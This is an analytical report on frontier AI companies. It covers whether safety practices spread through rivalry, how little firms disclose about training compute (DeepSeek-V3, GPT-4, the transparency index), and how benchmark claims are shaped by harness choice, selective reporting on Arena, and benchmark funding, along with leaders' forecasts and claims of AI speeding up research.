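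Amodei's best example comes from hiring. He asks candidates who accept a job because of some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he writes, the other companies become much more interested in the practice "almost without fail". He says something similar sometimes happens with customers and the media.

Some safety practices could pay for themselves by attracting researchers. Suppose a practice costs $20 million a year and attracts five researchers, each worth $5 million a year more to the company than the person it would otherwise have hired. The company gains $25 million a year, so it should adopt the practice even if it cares nothing about safety. But if postponing a flagship model costs $1 billion, the delay would have to attract 200 such researchers to pay for itself within a year. Competition for researchers should therefore spread cheap,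 visible practices much faster than expensive ones such as delaying a release.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the hiring story but doubts that the reasons candidates give show what researchers want. People who want to work at Anthropic know they have to fit its culture, so they may exaggerate how much a safety practice mattered to them, which could give the company they turned down a false impression.

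Mowshowitz's larger objection is that to lead the race to the top, Anthropic also has to race towards more powerful AI, which makes its rivals race harder. Amodei admits the tension, writing that the strategy works best for the leading company and that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He thinks Anthropic's record justifies the choice and says it has often given up revenue or part of its lead. Mowshowitz replies that the company only sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing. He also considers Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate", so he doesn't think persuading everyone to adopt them would be worth a faster race.

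The disagreement is partly about how dangerous AI is. Amodei believes that careful work can make the risks very small, so better habits across the industry would help a lot. If the problem is too hard for good habits to solve, the industry mainly needs more time, and Anthropic's success has left it with less. Amodei also concedes that a company in second place can improve other companies' practices, though not as much as the leader can. That weakens the case for leading, since a company slightly behind the leader would give up some influence but do less to speed everyone up.

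Investors also reward speed. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that spending on AI will exceed $7 trillion over five years. A researcher's job offer does little to offset the pressure to earn a return on that spending.

### Do good practices spread?

Amodei's hiring story makes his own company look good, so outside evidence is valuable. In footnotes to its framework, OpenAI says that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel those in Anthropic's policy, and that Meta's framework helped it choose which risks to track. Companies rarely credit competitors in public, so the footnotes are some of the best evidence that these companies read and borrow from each other's work.

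Safety frameworks also spread. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, followed by OpenAI in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. But governments contributed to this. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish such frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025. Meta and xAI published theirs that month, which suggests that they were responding more to the promise than to job applicants.

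It is also unclear whether rivalry led OpenAI to use embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI announced its first in November 2026 (OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*), a month after Anthropic, but the White House had also been encouraging the practice.

Companies can also copy each other's loopholes. Anthropic was the first to add an exception for rivals, followed by Google DeepMind and then OpenAI. This order doesn't prove copying, but it is at least as strong as evidence as the order in which the companies' frameworks appeared.

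The Future of Life Institute's safety grades allow a rough comparison. Between December 2024 and July 2025, Anthropic rose from C to C+, OpenAI from D+ to C, Google DeepMind from D+ to C−, xAI from D− to D and Meta from F to D. The Chinese developer Zhipu, now called Z.ai, fell from D to F. Most companies improved and the leading American ones moved closer together, as one would expect if Amodei is right. But the grades depend heavily on what companies publish, and the institute changed its criteria between the two editions. The highest grade was only a C+, which gives some support to Mowshowitz's complaint about the standard.

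### Separating rivalry from other causes

Companies might test less because they have automated the work, lack experience, or think their models are safe. Each cause should leave different evidence.

If automation is the main reason safety tests are getting shorter, they should get shorter whatever rivals are doing, and serious problems should not turn up more often after release. If rivalry is the main reason, the same company's tests should be shorter when it expects a competitor's launch and longer when it has a comfortable lead. A company that thinks the danger is small would test little even with a lead.

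It is hard to tell from public information whether rivalry or something else determines how long a company tests a model, as GPT-4 shows. OpenAI tested GPT-4 for six months when the company was far ahead of its competitors, which fits the rivalry explanation. But OpenAI also had fewer automated tests then and had never handled such a capable model, so testing might have taken six months regardless of competition.

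Inexperience could explain why xAI, then about two years old, released Grok 4 without a model card. But Google published the card for Gemini 2.5 Pro three weeks late even though its own researchers had proposed model cards as a standard document in 2018, so inexperience doesn't explain that delay.

OpenAI's own releases offer a better comparison. It rejected GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, when the race was close. On 9 November Anthropic took the lead with Fable 5.2, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about a week later. The timing could be a coincidence, since companies plan releases well in advance. OpenAI knows when it started and finished testing each model, how many hours people spent on the work, and whether it changed the pass marks. The assessors now working inside OpenAI could ask for the dates. If OpenAI tested GPT-6.2 as long and as strictly as GPT-6.1, the rivalry explanation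 would look weaker. A shorter test or a lower pass mark after 9 November would be the clearest evidence yet that a competitor's launch had reduced safety testing.

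## What firms reveal about model size and training compute

Outsiders usually can't tell how long a company tested a leading model or how large the model is. Size can mean the number of parameters, the amount of training data, the number of operations used in training, or the chips, electricity or money those operations took. DeepSeek published enough about DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model from December 2024, to give a figure for all six.

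| Measure | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|
| Parameters | 671 billion, of which 37 billion are active for each token |
| Training data | 14.8 trillion tokens |
| Operations in pretraining | About 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Chips | 2,048 Nvidia H800s, for 2.788 million chip-hours in total |
| Power | About 3 megawatts |
| Cost of the chip-hours | $5.576 million |

DeepSeek (2024) gives every figure except operations and power. The operations follow from the 6 × N × D rule, with N as the 37 billion active parameters. The power assumes 1,450 watts per chip, as for an H100. (The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China.)

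A company can advertise one of these numbers and withhold the others. Someone who knew V3's total parameters and token count, but not its active parameters, would calculate 6 × 10²⁵ operations, 18 times the correct figure. A parameter count alone is even less informative. DeepMind's Chinchilla performed better than the company's earlier Gopher, though it had only a quarter as many parameters. It trained on over four times as much text, so training each model took about the same number of operations.

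### How OpenAI stopped publishing sizes

In November 2019 OpenAI released the largest version of GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, along with its code and weights. The following year it withheld the weights of GPT-3 but published the model's size, 175 billion parameters. An appendix to the GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), showed how to calculate the training compute. Google and DeepMind were just as open at the time, so *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) could list the number of operations used to train each company's models, from 3.14 × 10²³ for GPT-3 to 2.5 × 10²⁴ for Google's PaLM.

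OpenAI stopped disclosing these details with GPT-4 in March 2023. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) withheld the model's size, hardware, training compute and data, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side", though he expected that to change (Vincent, *OpenAI co-founder on company's past approach to openly sharing research*).

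OpenAI still wanted people to know that GPT-4 was big. Fortune (2023) reported that Jakub Pachocki, now the company's chief scientist, attributed the model's improvement partly to its larger size and larger amount of training data. A chart in the technical report also shows that OpenAI had predicted GPT-4's performance from models trained with as little as a ten-thousandth of the compute. But the chart gives compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's, so readers can't tell how much GPT-4 used.

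*Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) used the chart to estimate GPT-4's size. The estimate was about 17 trillion parameters if GPT-4 used all of them for every token, or a base model of about 1.1 trillion if it used only some, as V3 does.

After DeepSeek's success in January 2025, Sam Altman said OpenAI had been on the "wrong side of history" about openness, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is 'on the wrong side of history'* (2025). That August, OpenAI released an open-weight model, gpt-oss, and disclosed that training it took 2.1 million H100-hours. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists this figure beside those of other open models. OpenAI has not published an equivalent training compute figure for the models it sells.

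### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities have graded AI companies' openness since 2023. They check 100 yes-or-no items, such as whether a company discloses the compute used in its final training run, and award one point for each yes. In 2025, two researchers independently scored every item, and the companies could then dispute the results or disclose more.

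| Edition | Companies scored | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 |

The rise in 2024 came largely from a change of method. The researchers asked companies to submit reports instead of relying on public information, and the companies disclosed new facts in those reports. The fall in 2025 is also hard to interpret, because *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) kept only 9 of the 100 items unchanged, made several of the others stricter, and added companies such as xAI, which scored 14.

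Some of the decline was real, though. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed its training compute in 2024 and stopped doing so in 2025. The share of companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

Companies disclosed least about their training data. They earned an average of 15% of the points for describing its size and contents, 25% for reporting how people use their models, and 26% for reporting compute. OpenAI and Anthropic got none of the nine compute points, and Google got one. Only IBM and Writer, which sell mainly to businesses, disclosed the compute for their final training runs. Wan and colleagues note that the models thought to have used the most compute come from the companies that disclose the least about it.

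They also argue that secrecy is largely a company's own choice, since IBM scored 95 in the same market. But IBM had little to lose from imitators, because its Granite 3 model cost about $10 million to build and was far from the frontier. DeepSeek is a better example because it earned four of the nine compute points with a model that competed with OpenAI's.

### Estimating compute from outside

When a company gives no figure, many people rely on Epoch AI's estimates. Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains that the institute prefers to count operations from the parameters and tokens, as in the V3 example. If it doesn't have those, it can multiply the chip time by the chip's peak speed and by utilisation, the fraction of that speed the chips reach in practice. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so for gpt-oss at 40% utilisation the calculation is

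2.1 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 3 × 10²⁴ operations

Utilisation in large training runs is typically 30 to 50%, which would put training compute between 2.3 and 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a range precise enough for most purposes.

For many closed models, Epoch AI knows neither the chip time nor the number of parameters. It can instead plot the benchmark scores of models whose compute is known against that compute, and read off how much compute a model with a given score probably needed. If a developer finds a method that achieves the same score with a quarter of the compute, the estimate will be four times too high. Epoch AI therefore warns against using these estimates to study how compute affects benchmark scores.

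Epoch AI rates its confidence in each figure. Nine times out of ten, the true value should be within a factor of 3 of a "confident" estimate, 10 of a "likely" one and 31 of a "speculative" one. Its GPT-4 estimate is speculative because it depends on secondhand reports of the hardware and training time. A speculative estimate of 10²⁵ operations ranges from 3.2 × 10²³, about what GPT-3 used, to 3.1 × 10²⁶.

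In December 2026, the research publication Our World in Data argued that AI companies should disclose how much compute they use (Ritchie 2026, *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*). Altman and Dario Amodei had both recently promised more openness, and their companies already have the numbers, so they could publish them immediately. None of the leading models on its timeline has a compute figure from its maker, and almost none of those from the past year has even an outside estimate.

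Ritchie wants the number because it would help show why AI is improving. Suppose a new model is as good as one trained with last year's methods and ten times last year's compute. If the developer used ten times as much compute, progress depends on how fast the world can build chip factories and power stations. If it used twice as much and its methods were five times as efficient, progress could continue even if chips ran short, and export controls on chips would do less to slow China.

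One reader of Ritchie's article objected that companies would count operations differently and that operations on old and new chips aren't equivalent. The objection is fair, since newer chips can do low-precision arithmetic much faster, and developers might disagree about whether to count the answers a model writes during reinforcement learning. But even if the companies' methods differed by a factor of two or three, their figures would be far better than estimates that can be wrong by a factor of 30.

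### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

DeepSeek's cost figure for V3 is correct but can mislead people. The company multiplied 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour to get $5.576 million. Pretraining took 2.664 million of those hours, training the model to handle longer documents took 119,000, and post-training took 5,000.

The chip-hours are believable. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) predicted about 2.5 million from standard formulas. *Buy versus Build an LLM* reports that Apertus-70B, a public Swiss model, took about 6 million chip-hours to train on a similar amount of text, but Apertus uses nearly twice as many parameters for each token.

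DeepSeek's report states that the $5.576 million figure excludes earlier research and experiments on the model's design, methods and data. The figure also leaves out salaries, the purchase price of the chips, and the cost of running the model for users. DeepSeek improved V3 by distilling reasoning from a model in its R1 series, and the figure doesn't include the cost of developing that model either.

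The omitted costs can exceed the cost of the final run. IBM spent $2 million of Granite's $10 million on the final pretraining run. If V3's pretraining made up the same share of the total cost, the whole project would have cost about $27 million. DeepSeek probably spent more than that, because it was developing new methods. The consultancy SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had spent "well over $500 million" on chips in total, according to Slashdot's *DeepSeek Has Spent Over $500 Million on Nvidia Chips*. DeepSeek used those chips for many models and still owned them afterwards, so that figure isn't the cost of V3 either.

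On 27 January 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that DeepSeek "said it spent only $5.6 million developing its model" and called this "peanuts" next to the billions that US technology companies had spent on AI. This compared the cost of renting chips for one training run with entire budgets. Nvidia lost a record $589 billion of market value that day, according to Reinicke in *Nvidia's rally shows DeepSeek fears were unfounded a year later*. DeepSeek may not have caused the fall, since the newsletter Understanding AI noted that the company's R1 model had already been out for a week and thought it more likely that traders had learned of Donald Trump's plan for tariffs on Taiwanese chips.

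Some readers noticed the mistake at the time. The New York Sun's *China's Bargain-Basement DeepSeek Deep Sixes Artificial Intelligence Stocks on Wall Street* called the figure misleading and quoted the exclusions. Amodei wrote in an essay that DeepSeek does not "do for $6M what cost US AI companies billions", as the Marketing AI Institute reported. He also wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, but declined to give an exact number. Sonnet's training cost was the right comparison for V3, and investors might have panicked less if American developers had already published such figures.

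### Gigawatts, chip counts and parameter counts

Companies that don't disclose how much compute they used to train a finished model often boast about what they plan to build. The table compares some of these announcements with later figures, mostly Epoch AI's estimates.

| Announcement | What followed |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, January 2025: its Stargate project would spend $500 billion on US data centres in four years, with a goal of 10 gigawatts | OpenAI was using 1.9 gigawatts from all its suppliers at the end of 2025 |
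| Musk, July 2025: xAI would have 50 million H100-equivalents within five years | It had about 0.62 million at the end of 2025 |
| Meta, January 2025: it would have more than 1.3 million AI chips by the end of the year | Meta's AI laboratory was using about 1 million H100-equivalents, and the rest of the company used others |
| Meta, April 2025: Llama 4 Behemoth would have nearly 2 trillion parameters | Meta never released it |

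Large plans for expanding computing capacity can be realistic. To reach 50 million H100-equivalents by mid-2030, SpaceXAI would have to grow its stock of chips about 2.6-fold a year, slightly slower than the world total has been growing. But companies don't use all their chips to train their own models. SpaceXAI rents some to Anthropic, and Meta uses some of its own for advertising.

Such announcements help a company attract investors, staff and suppliers, and competitors can't learn from them how to build a better model. OpenAI disclosed its 1.9 gigawatts in a January 2026 post by its finance chief, Sarah Friar, which presented the company's growing power capacity alongside its growing revenue. The figure is useful to investors but is little use for estimating the size of a model. OpenAI's estimated 1.74 million H100-equivalents could perform about 2 × 10²⁸ operations in a year at 40% utilisation,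 but the final training run of its best model might use 1% of that or 10%.

Musk has also announced parameter counts, saying in November 2025 that Grok 4 had three trillion parameters and that Grok 5 would have six trillion. Without the number of active parameters and training tokens, outsiders cannot use those totals to calculate training compute.

### Reasons for secrecy and for disclosure

Fear of imitation is a good reason to hide methods but a weaker one to hide total training compute. A rival that knew the total would learn roughly how much to spend and how efficient the leader's methods are, but not how to copy them. The number of active parameters may be more commercially sensitive. It largely determines how much a token costs to produce, so customers could use it to estimate a developer's profit margin and demand a discount.

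Security is a weak reason to withhold training compute figures, because knowing how many computing operations produced a model's weights does little to help someone steal them. Even companies that cite security when they withhold other facts discuss their defences. Wan and colleagues found that Anthropic and Google both disclose how they protect their weights from theft.

Copyright suits give companies a strong reason to hide where their training data came from. Anthropic settled one such suit, over books, for $1.5 billion in 2025. When The Verge asked Sutskever whether OpenAI could say definitively that its training data contained no pirated material, he did not reply. But a company could disclose how many tokens or operations it used without revealing who wrote the text.

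The public could use the withheld information. *Misinformation by Omission* (2025) traces how inaccurate estimates of AI's greenhouse-gas emissions spread through the press and scientific papers, and argues that better data from developers would help correct them. Customers also have a reason to ask what a model was trained on. Ben Schmidt of the AI company Nomic told Vincent that he wouldn't trust a self-driving car trained on data without snow.

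The case for disclosure seems strongest for total compute. A company could publish a rounded figure a few months after a model's release, which would answer much of Ritchie's question and give rivals little they could use. Rivals probably have good guesses already, since they regularly hire each other's researchers.

### What the law makes companies report

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risks" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Epoch AI expects a growing number of models to pass this threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. It must also record the model's parameters, training compute and energy use, and give these records to the Commission's AI Office on request. The public is entitled only to a summary of the training data.

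California's law on safety reports covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning, but the reports don't have to say how much compute was used. Developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. A similar New York law, signed in December 2025, gives companies 72 hours to report an incident.

An October 2023 executive order required companies to tell the US Commerce Department about training runs above 10²⁶ operations. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

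A high training-compute threshold can miss an important model. In DeepSeek's own tests, DeepSeek-V3 performed about as well as the leading closed models of the time, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Yet its pretraining used only about a third of the compute in the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of that in California's.

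## What firms claim their models can do

Companies usually publish a long list of a model's test scores on the day they release it, even when they won't reveal how large the model is. Few customers can test a model properly themselves, so the scores matter for sales. Most of the scores are accurate in the narrow sense that the model did get those answers right. But the company decides which results to publish and how to run the tests, and two honest testers can get very different scores for the same model.

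### How testers produce a score

The tester connects the model to a harness, the software that passes it the tasks, stores what it has done so far and gives it any tools. The tester also chooses how long the model may reason and how many attempts it gets.

The number of attempts alone can change a score a lot. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 solved 75.7% of the visual puzzles in a test called ARC-AGI-1 when the testers combined six attempts at each puzzle. With 1,024 attempts, it solved 87.5%, using about 170 times as much computing. Even with six attempts, o3 cost $27 a puzzle, compared with about $5 for a person, according to *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* by ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the test.

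A company also chooses which tests to advertise. Six models led at least one of the nine tests in Artificial Analysis' October index, so several companies could truthfully have claimed first place on a test.

Firms also choose which models to compare theirs with. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it reported that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer, at about 40 minutes per task. It compared this result with that of its own GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. This comparison helps existing customers decide whether to upgrade, but not someone choosing between Astra and Claude.

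Comparisons with people have the same problem. ARC Prize says humans can solve every game in its newest test, ARC-AGI-3, but OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. Both claims can be true because different people solve different games, and the score also depends on how few moves a player needs. A model that scored 60% would beat OpenAI's estimate for the average tester but fall well below ARC Prize's standard for humans.

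A model can also score well on a test because it has seen the questions before. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the nonprofit's technical report, reports top scores only on hidden tasks, to reduce the risk that developers have trained on the answers or tuned their models to the public examples.

### Two scores for GPT-6.2 Astra

ARC-AGI-3 consists of simple games without instructions, so the model has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize tests models with a standard harness and with a provider adapter. The standard harness gives every company's model the same basic interface, and the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The provider adapter uses features that the developer designed for its own model. For OpenAI's models, the adapter keeps the hidden reasoning from one move to the next and summarises the history when it gets too long.

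| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% or 81.2% | 97.7% |

The GPT-6.2 and Gemini figures come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), which gives 81.2% for Fable 5.2 on the standard harness. Mowshowitz gave 79% in November. Fable's 97.7% comes from ARC Prize's results page and presumably used the adapter. Each company can claim to be first because Anthropic leads in one column and OpenAI in the other.

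The argument over which column matters began in July 2026, when Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on the standard harness, beating GPT-5.6 Sol's previous record of 7.8% (The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*). Five days after that result, OpenAI published an explanation for Sol's low score, *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

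OpenAI found that the official software discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The software also dropped the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. With both problems fixed, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. The 38.3% isn't directly comparable with Opus 5's 30.2%, which came from the hidden games, where Sol had scored lower than on the public ones.

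OpenAI had an obvious reason to publish this when it did, but its argument is good. ChatGPT and the company's coding tool, Codex, both keep earlier reasoning, so the adapted score is closer to what a customer would get. ARC Prize replied that a fair comparison needs the same conditions for everyone, but the same harness can still suit one company's model better than another's. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* describes a dispute over whether ARC Prize had used an older type of connection that lacked some features.

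ARC Prize now publishes scores both with the adapter and on the standard harness. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* shows that the harness affected the model's score much more than the effort setting did. Across effort settings, Astra scored between 96.7% and 99.9% with the adapter and between 17.5% and 62.7% on the standard harness. The adapted runs also cost less, so the higher scores did not come from spending more on computing.

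OpenAI's launch announcement opened with the 99.9% score and didn't say there which harness had produced it. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objected that the same model scored 62.7% on the test's standard harness. Sol's 7.8% also came from the standard harness, so the comparable score is 62.7%. That was still a very large improvement in about two months, and OpenAI could have advertised it instead.

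### Publishing the best of many tries

Suppose a company has ten versions of a model, each with a 60% chance of solving any given task. On a test of 100 tasks, luck typically moves a score up or down by about five percentage points (√(0.6 × 0.4/100) ≈ 0.049). The best of the ten scores will on average be between 67% and 68%, which is above 60% by about 1.5 times that amount. If a competitor has a better model, with a 65% chance of solving each task, and tests it once, it will score below the company's best about two times in three.

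If the company tested its winning version again, the score would probably fall back to around 60%. On a longer test of 10,000 tasks, picking the best of ten versions would add less than one point.

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into scores, and a lead of 100 points means that voters are expected to prefer the higher-scoring model about 64% of the time. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that Arena let a few favoured companies test many versions of their models privately and publish only the score of the one they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon were among the main beneficiaries. Meta tested 27 versions in the months before it released Llama 4.

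In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. They also ran a test on the real site, where two identical copies of one model scored 17 points apart and two slightly different versions of another scored 38 points apart.

Arena's operators replied that any developer could test models before release and that a company that chose to run fewer tests had not been treated unfairly. They also said the simulation did not distinguish skill from luck. They compared the criticism to complaining that the best three-point shooter in basketball has a higher percentage than the average player.

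The operators' argument is reasonable, because choosing the best of several different models is ordinary product development, and customers benefit if the company then releases that model. The 100-point estimate depends on how much the ten versions differ. But differences in quality can't explain a 17-point gap between identical copies. Votes that arrive after the release should gradually correct a score that began too high by luck, though by then the company has already announced its rank. Both sides had an interest in the outcome, since several of the people who wrote the paper worked at Cohere, a Canadian developer with models on the site, and Arena depends on developers to supply it with models.

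Meta's use of Arena in April 2025 is harder to defend. Meta announced that Llama 4 Maverick had scored 1,417, which put it in second place. The score came from an "experimental" version that Meta had tuned for conversation, not the version people could download. When Arena tested the downloadable version, it came 32nd. Meta hadn't exactly lied, because its announcement mentioned the experimental version. Arena changed its rules afterwards.

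### OpenAI and FrontierMath

Companies sometimes fund the benchmarks used to test their models. Epoch AI built FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, with money from OpenAI, which also had access to most of the problems and their solutions. Epoch did not disclose the funding until 20 December 2024, the day OpenAI announced that o3 had scored about 25% on the benchmark. No other model had scored above 2%. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about OpenAI's role.

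Epoch said it should have been more open. It also said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems, and that Epoch was holding some problems back to check. In April 2025 Epoch tested the version of o3 that customers could buy, and it scored about 10%. The lower score does not prove that OpenAI cheated in December, because OpenAI had used a different version of o3 with more computing power, and Epoch had since changed the set of problems. But people who read about the 25% score could reasonably have expected the product to do better.

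The doubts about the mathematical ability of OpenAI's models have not lasted. GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath's hardest tier, and OpenAI's models have since helped to solve problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve for decades. Open problems are a good test because they have no known answers that could leak.

### What happens when the leaders are close

Rankings may also influence what developers build. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, treat the contest as a game in which each developer divides its spending between abilities such as coding, mathematics and writing. Its payoff is

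average chance of beating a rival's answer − cost of the investment

Each ability counts towards the average according to a weight set by whoever runs the ranking.

Suppose a developer is 100 points ahead of its only rival in coding and 100 points behind in writing, and the two count equally. An extra point in either adds the same amount to its chance of winning. But it has probably already made the easy improvements in coding, so a point in writing costs less, and it will spend more there. If every developer does this, the gaps between them shrink. Developers can still keep different strengths if, for example, one of them finds coding permanently cheaper to improve.

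Raman and colleagues compared the model's predictions with Arena's scores for 422 models from 59 organisations, from March 2024 to September 2026. Developers did improve most where they were behind. For every 10 points a developer trailed the leader in some category, its next release gained about 4.8 points more there. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the leader's advantage over the tenth-ranked model fell by 53%, and over the fiftieth by 66%. The number of developers within 100 points of the top rose 2.4-fold.

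The models remained different in their strengths. Google's and Meta's were relatively strong in creative writing and weak in coding and mathematics, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's had a different pattern. Customers on OpenRouter also spread their use more widely across developers. The number of developers, measured in equal-sized equivalents, rose 2.7-fold between January 2025 and August 2026.

The paper doesn't show that rankings caused any of this. Developers would probably have copied each other's methods without a public ranking. Arena measures which answers people like, so two models with similar scores can still differ widely on a difficult engineering job. That may be why the gap on Arena shrank while open-weight models were well behind on Artificial Analysis' harder tests.

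Selective reporting is probably more tempting when models' scores are close, though Raman and colleagues did not study this. A lucky 17 points would not change who is first if the leader is 100 points ahead, but it could determine which company can claim first place if five models are within 20 points of each other.

### Company leaders' forecasts

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened and found that company leaders' predictions, which people often dismiss as advertising, were only slightly too optimistic. Advances they expected within six months took six to 18 months. Nearly everyone else underestimated progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, were among the furthest off. AI researchers did better but still expected progress to be slower than it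 was.

Forecasters underestimated progress in mathematics the most. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess was that AI would not solve a famous open problem until about 2054. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis. Todd had predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but models reached 94% by September. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few who expected such progress, and Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI companies, called his forecast "pure fantasy".

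Todd had argued in early 2025 that AI might do most work as well as people by 2030, so the result favors that view, although the article also reports Todd's own forecasting errors. Forecasts for shorter periods were also more accurate than the headline suggests. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a median forecast of 40% on FrontierMath for the end of 2025, when the actual score was 40.7%. The same survey's forecast for Cybench, a test of hacking skill, was 20 points too low.

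Todd's verdict on company leaders is an average, and some well-known predictions came out much worse than others.

| Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|
| Musk, March 2024: AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025 | It wasn't, on any ordinary meaning of "smarter" |
| Amodei, October 2024: AI smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields could arrive as early as 2026 | True in parts of mathematics, but not in most fields by early December 2026 |
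| Altman, January 2025: the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce | Programmers adopted agents quickly, but wider effects were hard to see |
| Amodei, March 2025: AI would write 90% of code within three to six months | Not across the industry, though Amodei later said that many teams at Anthropic had reached it |
| Altman, June 2025: systems that can find new insights would probably arrive in 2026 | Correct, at least in mathematics |
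| Musk, August 2025: Grok 5 would be out by the end of the year | The newest Grok in ARC Prize's results was still Grok 4.7 in September 2026 |

Musk's two predictions were the worst, and the one about Grok 5 concerned his own company's product. Several of the others are hard to judge because they use words like "could" and "might". Famous predictions are also a poor sample, since people remember the bold ones.

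Company leaders have an advantage over other forecasters because they see models months before the public does. When Altman predicted new insights in 2026, he may already have known what OpenAI's researchers were getting from unreleased models. The leaders' better record doesn't rule out some salesmanship, because a person with inside information can exaggerate a little and still be more accurate than other forecasters.

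Some of the worst exaggeration is about what a result means. In *OpenAI’s amazing — but vastly oversold — new model Astra*, Marcus accepted that Astra was remarkable but objected to people who inferred from its successes that AI had surpassed humans in general. Musk took Astra as evidence of the Singularity, the point at which AI progress runs away from human control or understanding. ARC Prize was more careful about its own test, saying that Astra's near-perfect score did not make it equal to a human in general, because the test's games have fixed rules and clear goals.

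### Is AI speeding up AI research?

Claims that AI can improve AI are especially valuable to a company and hard to check. If they are true, the company's lead may grow, which would appeal to investors but alarm most other people.

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. An internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, and the company attributed Gemini 4 Argon's unusually high score to more compute and organisational investment. About six weeks later, in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International.

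The two statements could both be true. Google released more models between them, and AI may have helped more with those. AI could also have been a major factor without speeding up progress, if progress would have slowed without it. But each statement also suited Google at the time. Public worry about AI was high in October, and by late November the company was explaining a run of fast releases.

There has been a similar argument about the idea that Claude Mythos had made Anthropic's staff four times as productive. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote that if this were true, it would "radically shorten" his estimate of the time until very powerful AI arrives. His article on the subject is in a reading list in 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*

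A fourfold gain in staff productivity would make research less than four times as fast. Suppose a project takes ten months, half of it staff work and half waiting for experiments to finish. If the staff work four times as fast, the project still takes 1.25 + 5 = 6.25 months, so research is only 1.6 times as fast. Employees may also misjudge how much time a tool saves them. A developer could get better evidence by giving some teams its newest model, making others wait, and comparing how long similar projects take.

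### Which claims outsiders can check

Outsiders can most easily check the test scores of models already on sale. When ARC Prize verifies a score, it uses hidden tasks and a single run at each setting, so a company can't submit several runs and keep the best. It discloses donations from AI companies and promises to publish results within 30 days of a model's release, whether or not the company likes them. But it has to send its hidden tasks to the companies' computers and rely on agreements not to keep them. Its written policy caps each run at $10,000, yet every Astra run in its table cost more.

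Checking whether a high-scoring model is useful takes more work. Hong tried this by testing models on real tasks at Epoch AI, and none passed. Outsiders can check scores for unreleased models only if the company gives them access. The same is true of claims about research speed, though evaluators embedded in the company could ask for the records.

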